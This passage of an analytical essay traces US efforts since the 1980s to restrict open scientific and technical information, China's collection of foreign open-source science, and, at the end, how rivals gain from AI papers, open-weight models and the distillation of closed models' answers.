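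The comparison with trade secrets is the weakest part of Inman's argument. A professor can avoid a company's restrictions by turning down its money, but Inman's proposal also covered research that the government had not paid for. His point about reasons is harder to answer, but it meant that outsiders had to take the government's word for the danger, and the evidence he gave in public was thin.

At a House hearing that spring, Inman conceded that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem". Hilts reports in *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology* that he attributed 70 percent of the loss to espionage, and only a small percentage of the rest to scientists who failed to keep sensitive work secret. But he expected the Soviets to turn to other sources as the government got better at stopping their spies. This is his best argument, because it would hold even if the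 Soviets had so far learned nothing of value from American papers.

The 70 percent figure is less informative than it sounds because it must have included some open material. Inman told a Senate subcommittee in May that it covered everything useful that the Soviet and East European intelligence services acquired, by "clandestine, technical, and overt" means. Inman (1982), in *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, also said that the Soviets thoroughly collected anything public that would help them aim their espionage. A paper with harmless contents could therefore do damage by showing a spy which laboratory to approach. Inman's claim fits the way Soviet designers wrote their requests, but the same argument would be a reason to restrict almost any paper on a useful subject.

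### The San Diego conference

The Defense Department acted that August, at an optics conference in San Diego whose participants came from 30 countries and included four Russians. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might violate the export rules. The next morning defence officials called speakers to a hotel room, one by one, and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance to present it. One engineer recalled that nobody had asked speakers to withdraw, but that the penalties for breaking the export laws were frightening enough.

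Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* describes these interviews and reports that more than 150 of 626 papers were withdrawn. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) puts the number at more than 90 of about 500. None of the papers was classified. A Pentagon spokesman told Science News that most fell under the arms export rules, so presenting them to an audience with Soviet members required a munitions licence. He blamed the timing on contractors, who had submitted many of the papers only two or three weeks before the meeting.

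Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, claimed that the action had averted "a significant security disaster". At least one paper had an obvious military use, since it dealt with small adjustable mirrors that could go into larger ones to send a laser beam to a satellite and down to a submerged submarine. But Hajime Sakai, who taught physics at the University of Massachusetts, said that everything in his two withdrawn papers came from the open literature or his own experiments. By the following February, Physics Today expected many of the papers to be cleared and appear in the published proceedings. If they were, Soviet readers got them a few months late, unless the authors first removed the important details.

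A similar episode followed in New Orleans in early 1983, where the Optical Society of America and the IEEE had arranged a session on military uses of optical fibres. After the Army labelled one paper sensitive, its author withdrew it, the other speakers withdrew theirs, and the organisers cancelled the session. Throughout the meeting, the nearby exhibit hall included a Hughes Aircraft optical fibre system that could potentially be used in an antitank missile.

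Officials soon found less dramatic methods. In 1983 and 1984, several conferences and short courses on composite materials admitted only American citizens. In 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 more papers at a meeting of the same optics society, this time under research grants that required researchers to submit their work for review. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reported that the Pentagon barred some papers altogether and allowed others only if no foreigners were in the room. Such grant conditions are easier to defend legally because the researcher has agreed to them.

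Restrictions can also drive researchers away. Ackland and Atlas described a $225 million Defense Department program to keep the American lead in military electronics. Major universities declined to take part because the department limited publication and barred foreign nationals from the research, so the program lost some of the researchers whose help the department wanted.

### The Corson panel

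Before the San Diego conference, the Defense Department and the NSF had asked the National Academies to study the problem. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that autumn. Its members saw secret intelligence and heard from scientists and universities. They also received an independent analysis from RAND and a paper by Cornell staff on opinion at the major research universities. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the panel wrote a classified version of its intelligence findings.

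The panel found a substantial and serious transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but "very little" of it came from universities and open scientific communication. Soviet scientists may still have learned from American journals, since this finding concerned only the share of the total transfer. But the panel seriously doubted that they could get much direct military benefit from such reading in the near term. Inman had said nearly the same about the share. He and the panel disagreed mainly about the future and about whether a small leak justified broad controls.

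The National Academies panel recommended no restriction of any kind on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these tests:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
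- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The last test alone exempts a lot of science from restriction, because American controls achieve little if Soviet engineers can read the same result in a Swedish journal. The panel expected only a few narrow "gray areas" to pass all four tests. Its example was research on large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research could merge directly into manufacturing methods.

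If research met the panel's criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed two kinds of restriction, both by written agreement. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working on a project it funded, though not from the campus or its classes. It could also see certain manuscripts when the author sent them to a publisher, and would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel opposed using export rules to impose such restrictions, and it wanted agencies to record every restriction they imposed. It also saw little value in the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages and was partly classified, so some people bound by it could not read it.

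The panel preferred security by accomplishment after comparing how a control would affect each side. The Soviets were determined collectors with many channels, some outside American jurisdiction, so a control would delay them only temporarily. It would also slow American research and training, when the panel already expected a shortage of scientists and engineers to limit how fast American technology advanced. If a control delayed the Americans more than the Soviets, it would narrow the lead it was meant to protect. The argument is sound, but the panel measured neither delay, so its conclusion that openness was usually better was a judgement.

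### Directive 189

President Reagan adopted the core of this advice in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

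The policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security required controls on federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government would impose them through classification. Each agency had to decide whether to classify the research before it awarded a grant or contract, and then review its awards periodically.

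Under this rule, a researcher should know the terms before starting work, rather than learning them on the first morning of a conference. The rule also makes control harder for the agency, because most universities refuse classified work or do it only off campus, and an official who wants secrecy may have to find another laboratory.

The directive barred agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which was a large exception. In a covering memorandum that Physics Today later quoted, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, wrote that agencies kept their power to control unclassified information under laws made expressly for that purpose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article on the directive, called this a loophole. The arms export law that officials had used in San Diego was such a statute.

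The definition also has a weakness, because it depends on what scientists ordinarily do with their results. An experiment may no longer count as fundamental if the researcher accepts a contract that restricts publication. But scientists had fought for the policy, and Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed it as a milestone. It was still policy in 2008, when the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research*, a memorandum to the armed services, cited the directive and attached a copy.

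### Databases and the aggregation argument

Another Reagan directive had already started a separate attempt to control unclassified information in computers. Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gave the NSA control over all government computer systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* by the privacy group EPIC.

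The argument for protecting unclassified records was that harmless items can add up to a secret, which is called aggregation. The government had used this argument against *The Progressive*, and the 1985 white paper applied it to databases. Suppose one report gives the number of missiles the Army has bought, another how often they fail in tests, and a third how long repairs take. An analyst with all three can estimate how many missiles would work on the first day of a war, a figure the Army would certainly classify. Searching a paper library for the three reports might take weeks, but a computer could find them in minutes.

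Aggregation does work, as American intelligence showed when it re-sorted the Moscow telephone directory by address. James Bamford, a lawyer, used it to study the NSA for his book *The Puzzle Palace*, reading more than 6,000 pages of the agency's unclassified staff newsletters. Newsweek reported in 1982 that one employee's obituary mentioned a posting to Yakima, Washington, which alerted Bamford to an NSA listening complex nearby.

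Aggregation, however, has no obvious limit as a basis for restriction, because almost any record could complete some secret and no official can foresee every combination. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to a finished article and identify the passages that worried it. Database users combine records privately, so the government would have to restrict the individual records, including many that would never be part of any secret.

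The Office of the Secretary of Defense warned that its own proposal to screen public databases might slow American research. One option it suggested, limiting access to sensitive entries to American and allied defence contractors, would have shut out civilian engineers and university scientists as well as the Soviets.

The government went ahead in October 1986, when John Poindexter, then national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its full title refers only to federal systems, but EPIC describes it as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government, and database companies had reason to fear that it would be applied to them. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who chaired a House committee, compared the policy to Orwell's Big Brother and called it "an unprecedented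 expansion of the military's influence into our society". Poindexter later resigned over the secret sale of arms to Iran. When he appeared before the committee in March 1987, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself, as Physics Today reported.

Frank Carlucci, his successor, withdrew the new category that same month. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which moved authority over unclassified data to a civilian agency and left the NSA to give technical help. A trade association of information companies called the law a tremendous step forward, according to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*. Nobody seems to have shown that the policy kept any useful report from the Soviets while it lasted.

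### The FBI and the libraries

The FBI tried to monitor the people who read unclassified technical literature instead of removing it from libraries. From the 1960s, its agents asked librarians, mostly at academic and technical libraries, to report "suspicious" users and people with foreign-sounding names. The bureau called this the Library Awareness Program, and librarians could refuse to take part.

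The FBI had a real case to support its concern about Soviet use of libraries. In 1986 it arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had recruited a graduate student to collect unclassified technical information from university libraries. Agents then concentrated on the New York area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI*. In a report to the Senate, quoted in Chronicles, the bureau argued that Soviet readers could use public libraries to spot an emerging technology before the government could classify or restrict it. William Sessions, the FBI's director, remarked that people did not come to a technical library to read "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". The bureau also accused the KGB of stealing microfiche on a large scale and trying to recruit librarians.

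Many librarians were furious when the program became public in 1987. Sessions said it was limited to New York, but a House subcommittee heard testimony that it was more widespread than the bureau had acknowledged, and the head of a research library association testified that eighteen libraries had reported FBI approaches. The American Library Association condemned the program in July 1988. The FBI then ran checks on 266 people to find out whether the criticism was a Soviet campaign, according to an internal memo reported in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*.

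The bureau arrested Zakharov before it stepped up its work in the libraries, so his case shows that it could catch a recruiter without watching readers generally. The program could not have stopped much reading, because a Soviet collector who attracted attention at one library could go to another or send an American student with a familiar-sounding name.

### Encryption code in court

The last of these disputes was again about cryptography, and in it the government came closest to a constitutional defeat. By the 1990s anyone could put an encryption program on the internet, where foreigners could copy it, but the government still treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the instructions a programmer writes. In 1992 he asked the State Department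 whether he needed a licence. It told him he did, and he sued in 1995.

The government argued that it was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. A reader of an ordinary physics paper still has to build something to use the result, but a computer can turn source code into a working cipher almost at once. But cryptographers also use source code to explain their methods exactly to one another. The government weakened its position by allowing exports of the same code when it was printed in a book. A foreign reader could type it in or scan it, so the rule delayed a determined foreign service by perhaps a few days.

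Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing system for encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Bill Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and in 1997 Patel ruled against those as well. A federal appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, without firm deadlines or court review.

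Support for the controls was fading for practical reasons too. Congress had asked a National Research Council panel of 20 academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs for advice, and the panel's 500-page report recommended relaxing the controls. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the panel concluded that arms control laws did not meet the security needs of an information society. Wallerstein had raised the same concern in 1982, when far fewer businesses depended on encryption.

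The appeals court agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges and withdrew its decision. In January 2000, before those judges could rule, the government changed the regulations to let people post most publicly available encryption code online if they notified officials. As in the *Progressive* case, it backed down before a higher court could issue a final ruling on whether the government may stop someone from publishing unclassified technical work.

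## China's technical intelligence system and its collection today

Washington designed its controls of the 1980s with Soviet readers in mind, but by about 1990 China was the largest foreign customer of the National Technical Information Service, which sells the US government's unclassified reports. The service sent China a shipment every week. Huo and Wang mention this only in passing in their 1991 manual for collectors of defence technology, since the purchases were lawful and routine.

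### The institutions and the word *qingbao*

China has organised its reading of foreign science under statutes dating from 1958, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET credits this reading with helping China develop nuclear and other strategic weapons. The main civilian body is the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which does much of the work that VINITI did in Moscow. A separate China Defense Science and Technology Information Center serves the weapons industry. Huo and Wang taught there and considered it the better source for weapons engineers because the civilian institute covered every subject.

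Ministries, provinces and large cities had their own collections, and small county offices gathered practical advice for local farms and factories. In their chapter *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, Huo and Wang put the total at about 4,000 organisations. CSET later estimated that some 100,000 people work in the system. That number includes analysts and collectors of published material, so it is not comparable with the roughly 1,000 officers of the KGB's Directorate T.

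They all handle *qingbao*, a word that covers both "information" and "intelligence". The translator of Huo and Wang had to choose between the two each time, and wrote "intelligence agency" but "information retrieval". The book would probably have alarmed fewer Americans if its title had used "information" instead of "intelligence". CSET suggests that having one word for both may help explain why Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting.

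China's circumstances probably explain more than its vocabulary does. Huo and Wang recall that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both denying China technology, and China was also isolating itself, so its scientists had little to rely on but the literature. Chinese specialists can also tell the two ideas apart, and Huo and Wang spend much of their first chapter, *A Summary of Collection Work*, distinguishing them.

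### The 1991 manual

Huo and Wang sort sources into four kinds, according to where the knowledge is stored.

| Source | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Newest information; the listener can ask questions and watch the speaker's expression | People forget or distort it; chances to hear it are random; the listener needs good command of the language |
| Physical samples | Engineers can measure and test them; cheaper and quicker than importing a whole technology | Collectors can afford only a few; analysis needs good specialists; visitors cannot take an exhibit apart |
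| Documents | Plentiful, cheap, durable and searchable | Slow to appear; harder to put to use than speech or samples |
| Databases | Quick and thorough searches; easy to update; usable from far away | People need a machine to read them; expensive to build; hard to secure |

Huo and Wang thought Chinese scientists relied too heavily on documents. Many undervalued conversation and avoided databases because of the fees or because they found them mysterious. Huo and Wang expected both sources to become more important, and they were plainly right about databases.

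Huo and Wang were frank about how badly the system worked. Collecting organisations bought the same foreign journals, and each tried to build its own complete library. Some regions had more material than anyone read, while engineers elsewhere could not get what they needed. Foreign prices were rising as the Chinese currency fell. Managers treated collectors as clerks who ticked off deliveries. Huo and Wang envied the Soviet rule that generally allowed the whole country only three to five subscriptions to any foreign journal. China's defence industry had begun to coordinate its purchases only in 1986, starting with the most expensive periodicals.

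Collectors usually judged their success by how much they had gathered, or by whether an expert called it useful. Huo and Wang wanted them to estimate the probability of finding what a user needed before the user's deadline, using methods from search theory, a branch of mathematics that armed forces developed for locating targets. But they had no working model. Few users could say exactly what they needed, and some military users would not say, which made the problem harder.

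Judging by these complaints, China does not have a single system that absorbs everything the West publishes. Soviet engineers had used only about a fifth of the documents their collectors brought home for military research, and the Chinese system evidently had a similar problem.

### American government reports

Huo and Wang describe American government reports in detail, down to the suppliers' street addresses. The AD series, which covers research the Pentagon pays for, was a major source for weapons engineers. About 20,000 of these reports came out openly each year. By Huo and Wang's count, 45 percent of AD reports were open, 39 percent were unclassified but restricted, and 16 percent were secret or confidential.

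From 1975, a letter in each report's serial number generally showed its status: A for open, B for restricted and C for classified. By the end of 1985 the Pentagon had declassified or lifted the restrictions on more than 113,000 reports, so collectors could buy reports that had been off limits a few years earlier. China's defence information centre had been acquiring the open reports since the early 1960s, although the United States banned nearly all trade with China until 1971.

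Congress was another rich source because the Pentagon had to justify its budget there each year. Huo and Wang especially recommended three Pentagon reports, which set out American weapons plans, spending and test results. The reports also described how the Pentagon saw the Soviet Union, so Chinese analysts could use them to study a second adversary. NASA reports needed more care because, as Huo and Wang found in 1985, only about 15 percent were NASA's own. The rest came from other agencies and more than twenty foreign countries. One index that year listed 13 Chinese reports in English translation.

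The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics numbered its conference papers, and in 1984 a Chinese researcher investigated why so many numbers were missing. Some conferences had attracted too few papers, but in other cases the author had withdrawn or the content was secret. Flerov had drawn a much larger conclusion from missing papers in 1942, but gaps are easier to spot in a numbered series.

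The Pentagon's 1985 white paper, which the manual cites alongside Mikhailov's book, was also in the AD series. Its accession number, AD-A 160564, means that anyone could buy it. Chinese collectors could therefore learn from both a Soviet expert and the American complaint about Soviet methods.

Huo and Wang also retell the *Progressive* case to show the role of luck. They say reviewers at the Los Alamos laboratory went through 388,000 classified documents in 33 days, each reading about two a minute, and wrongly released some 19,400, including at least eight highly secret ones on thermonuclear weapons. Their account is unreliable about Morland, since they first say he copied a top secret report from the library and later say he never saw a classified document. They concluded, sensibly enough, that nobody can predict such a mistake, so collectors should check the likely places regularly.

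### The "80 percent"

The most quoted claim from the manual is that China gets 80 percent of its military intelligence from open sources. Huo and Wang wrote that "in foreign countries it is believed" that public materials can supply 80 percent or more of intelligence. They did not measure the figure themselves, and they credited it to "probability analysis" without naming anyone who had done it.

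They are partly to blame for the confusion. About a page later, they wrote that 20 percent or less of "our intelligence" had to come from special means, as if the foreign figure described China. Those means included satellites, electronic eavesdropping, and agents who buy or steal.

Newspapers then dropped the attribution. In December 1999 the Taipei Times, summarising a magazine article, presented the 80 percent as the manual's own claim about what the Chinese military needed. A year later, Gertz (2000), in *Chinese espionage handbook details ease of swiping secrets*, wrote that more than 80 percent of all Chinese spying focused on open-source material, although the figure had started as a belief about intelligence in general. Gertz also quoted a line about judging collection by quantity as though the manual recommended it, but the line comes from a list of outdated attitudes that Huo and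 Wang wanted collectors to abandon.

According to Gertz, American counterintelligence officials called the Chinese use of unclassified information one of the book's "most startling revelations". By Becker's account, American intelligence had relied just as heavily on open sources about the Soviet bloc in the 1950s, so it should not have startled them. The weekly shipments and the complete sets of American reports in Chinese libraries are better evidence of how much China relied on open sources than any percentage.

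The Chinese military still works this way, with newer tools. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes private firms, state enterprises and universities that help the military collect and analyse open material from the internet. Recorded Future also sells intelligence, so it has some interest in making intelligence work look important.

### Science diplomats and their lists

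A Chinese company that wants a foreign technology can send the Ministry of Science and Technology a form describing the partner it needs. The ministry passes these requests to more than 140 science diplomats at embassies and consulates in 52 countries. They look for suitable companies and laboratories, list them in a monthly bulletin and help arrange meetings with Chinese investors.

A Soviet weapons designer also began with a written request. The VPK kept its lists secret and often had the KGB get what was on them, whereas the Chinese ministry published its bulletin, usually hoping for a contract.

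*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) examined all 642 projects in the bulletin from 2015 to 2020. About half concerned biotechnology or artificial intelligence. Others were harmless, such as an automatic floor cleaner. A few had clear military uses, such as the Israeli Aerostar drone, which American, Dutch and Polish forces had operated. Russia was the source of 112 projects, more than any other country, followed by the United States with 77.

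The consulate in Houston supplied 89 percent of the American entries until Washington ordered it to close in July 2020. Only one more American project appeared between the closure and the study. The closure seems to have shut the channel effectively, but the pandemic was also disrupting business travel, and companies can look for Chinese investors without a consulate's help.

To find out whether the lists led to anything, Fedasiuk and colleagues picked 30 of the companies at random. They found that 14 had later worked with a Chinese firm or otherwise exposed their technology. Eight had not, and they could not tell about the other eight.

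Some of the 14 are convincing, such as the Belgian maker of semiconductor equipment that formed a joint venture with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences eleven months after the diplomats recommended it. Others prove little. In one, a South Korean electronics firm had attended a conference in Chengdu, and in another, a software developer from a British sensor company had taken an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. A Chinese company had bought the Norwegian firm Goodtech five days before the diplomats filed their report on it. The study acknowledges that in a few cases the Chinese connection came before the diplomats' report, but it has no comparison group of similar companies that the diplomats never listed. Many of these firms wanted Chinese money and might have found it without the diplomats.

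Hidden funding is more troubling. In 2017 a Communist Party office in Hunan province paid at least $178,000 toward research projects in nine countries and routed the money through Chinese universities. A foreign scientist who accepts a university's grant may not know that the party funded it, and so cannot weigh the risk.

### Talent programs and investment

Recruiting people is one way to obtain tacit knowledge, and China has tried it from the start. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) cites a 1950 letter in which a Chinese scientific association asked colleagues in the United States to come home. In 2006 the government set up Project 111 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes. The better-known Thousand Talents Plan followed in 2008.

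*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) reports hundreds of such programs. Some bring a scientist to China for a year or more. Under a "two bases" arrangement, a scientist keeps his job abroad and sends information back to China. Scientists can legally change jobs or advise a foreign university, but they commit a crime if they take an employer's secrets or lie to the government about a second post.

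Far more people went abroad simply to study. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020), which advises Congress, put the number of Chinese students and research scholars in the United States at about 68,000 in 2006–07 and 370,000 in January 2020. It described China's scholarships for study abroad as part of a system for transferring technology. But these totals include every undergraduate as well as anyone under orders to collect information, so they don't measure how much collection took place.

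China also obtains technology through ordinary business. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the government encouraged Chinese firms to buy foreign companies, invest in start-ups and open research centres abroad, and invited foreign AI companies to set up laboratories in China. Hannas and Chang note that the system's targets have moved over the decades from components to the technology for making them and then to basic science.

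Hannas and Chang classify all these channels as legal, illegal or "extralegal", the last meaning that outsiders cannot see enough to judge. This third label is too broad, because they apply it to the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information and its defence counterpart, whose main recorded activity is buying publications from willing sellers. Their overall judgement is more careful. They conclude that the main practices that bring AI technology to China are not illegal, though many of the transfers go unnoticed elsewhere.

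They also found much of the network disorganised and repetitive, as Huo and Wang had in 1991. New programs piled up on old ones, and the collection done for a favoured project could not normally be traced to any one office. Since then the party has tightened its control. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the country's whole scientific agenda, according to the Hoover Institution (2025).

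### Theft in the courts

Court cases are better evidence of illegal collection than estimates of its total cost, because defendants can challenge prosecutors' claims. In November 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal GE Aviation's technology for composite engine fans. In 2017 a GE engineer had accepted an expenses-paid invitation to lecture at a university in Nanjing. Xu met him there under a false name and later asked for specific technical material. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

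Xu used the lecture, an ordinary academic event, to choose a target. Inman described this danger in 1982, when he said that the Soviets used public material to aim their espionage. But the FBI stopped Xu by watching his approach to one engineer, without restricting lectures.

### Joint research with American money

American and Chinese scientists write thousands of papers together, and US federal agencies have paid for part of that work. In September 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding about 1,400 papers, published over two years, with Pentagon support and Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence industry. In December the committee reported about 4,300 papers with Energy Department support and Chinese partners, about half of which involved defence-linked partners.

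These counts show that agencies often failed to ask who the other partner in a project was, but they don't measure what China learned. The papers are public, so a Chinese weapons laboratory could read them whoever wrote them. A partner also gains early access, data and know-how, which may be valuable but cannot be counted from a list of titles. The American partner gains the same things from the Chinese side. The term "defence-linked" is loose too, since it can cover a large technical university where most departments do civilian work.

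The SAFE Research Act, a broad measure that the US House added to its annual defence bill in 2025, would have denied federal research money to scientists with recent ties to listed Chinese institutions. Universities and scientific societies objected, and negotiators dropped it that December. In June 2026 lawmakers introduced further bills to cut federal funding to universities with links to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Phayul's *US lawmakers introduce bills to cut federal funding to universities* (2026).

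The agencies moved faster than Congress. In July the National Science Foundation announced that it would ban all work with restricted entities, including their employees, instead of approving it case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funds (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). By October the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

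None of these measures stops anyone from publishing. Like the Pentagon's grant conditions of 1985, they limit whom the government funds. They suit the problem better than limits on journals would, because know-how passes between people who work together. Their weakness is that they are too broad, since a ban on every employee of a university applies to its botanists as well as its missile engineers.

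A wider federal rule was under discussion in August 2026. Critics warned that it could lead to "near-complete decoupling" of American and Chinese science, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, had a strong interest in publicising the objections, but American universities had independently objected to the 2025 bill.

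### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried prosecuting people for not disclosing ties to China. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Xu's prosecution became one of its successes. But the department also charged university scientists without accusing them of stealing anything, mostly for failing to report Chinese posts or grants.

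Some of those scientists had lied. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of making false statements about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and of hiding income from it. The prosecution did not keep his know-how out of China, since in 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

Others were innocent. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges of concealing from NASA that he held a post at a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose the connections in question.

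The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence that racial prejudice motivated the cases. But he accepted that grouping them under one heading had contributed to a harmful perception of bias.

The earlier case of Wen Ho Lee should have served as a warning. In 1999 the FBI suspected Lee, a Taiwanese-born weapons scientist at Los Alamos, of giving China nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling classified data, and the judge apologised to him.

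Some people who took Chinese collection seriously also opposed the initiative. Emily Weinstein, who helped write the study of the science diplomats, and a colleague argued in a 2021 article that the program was counterproductive. Hannas and Chang, who doubted that any pressure would make China give up its methods, recommended easier immigration for people with AI skills. Scientists who settle in the United States bring their know-how with them, and treating them with suspicion gives them a reason to leave.

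### What Americans could lose

Every capable government reads other countries' science. CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics* quotes Hannas calling China's gathering of open-source material "arguably the most benign aspect" of its effort. He and CSET want the United States to gather more of this material itself, with a national centre for analysing foreign science.

American scientists have more Chinese research to read than they did in 1991. In 2019 Hannas and Chang rejected the idea that China merely copies, and *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes a highly capable Chinese system. Beijing's export rules are stronger evidence of this capability, because a government has little reason to restrict technology that its rivals already have. China banned exports of technology for making rare-earth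 magnets in December 2023 and restricted exports of the know-how for making advanced battery cathodes in July 2025. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports a proposal that would extend such controls to 63 technology sectors.

In fields like these, an American who gives up a Chinese partner may lose more know-how than he protects. Collins found that Western physicists struggled for years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire, and the same could happen with Chinese batteries. China is expanding its scientific partnerships while making its own information harder to get. The Quincy Institute's *China's Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* is therefore too generous to Beijing when it argues that China is expanding its role in world science while American security rules get in the way of engagement.

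In spring 2023, CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, cut off many foreign universities' access to its dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes tighter controls on information in general, journalists' difficulty getting visas, and public warnings about foreign spies. Victor writes that open sources on China are still usually cheaper and easier to use than secret ones, but have become harder to collect. Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, advises researchers to revisit the methods their predecessors used when China was last this isolated.

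Fedasiuk and colleagues could study the science diplomats' wish list only because the ministry had posted it online. As China closes such sources, foreigners will depend more on colleagues who still visit Chinese laboratories, but the new American rules will reduce the number who can visit.

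## What rivals obtain from AI papers, published models and paid access

A Chinese AI laboratory can find good American work without a science diplomat, by reading papers, downloading code and open-weight models, and hiring people who have worked in American laboratories. The strongest American models are closed, meaning their makers keep the trained parameters private and sell only the use of the models. These models can still help a rival, because a customer can save a model's answers and train another model on them. Most of the recent American complaints about Chinese AI are about this technique, which is called distillation.

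### Five channels

| Channel | What a rival gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method, and evidence that it works | Training data, failed attempts, much of the engineering |
| Code | Working software for training or running a model | The trained parameters, and usually the data |
| Open weights | A finished model to run, study and modify | The data and the full recipe |
| Paid access to a closed model | Answers to train on | The parameters, and often the reasoning behind the answers |
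| Hired staff | Tacit knowledge, including what did not work | The former employer's data, software and colleagues |

Papers, code and staff come without computing power, the hardest thing to replace. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, published a detailed technical report on its V3 model. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million. DeepSeek acknowledged that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. To repeat the training, a reader would need some 2,000 of those chips for about two months, as well as the data, which DeepSeek did not release.

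Open weights spare a rival the cost of training a model, but the rival still needs chips to run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with two trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which is all the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to reconstruct the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released.

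Paid access is the only one of the five channels that includes computing power, since the seller's chips produce every answer.

Staff matter most where papers give little detail. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. But a laboratory can achieve a lot with people trained at home. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had been at an American institution. Chinese engineers can also read a great deal of good work by colleagues in China. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41 percent worked in China in 2025 and 34 percent in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies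 Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

### How distillation works

The distiller starts with a list of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. He sends them to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves its answers. He discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code to see if it works. Then he trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

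L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. L is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. After enough examples the student usually improves on similar problems that were not on the list.

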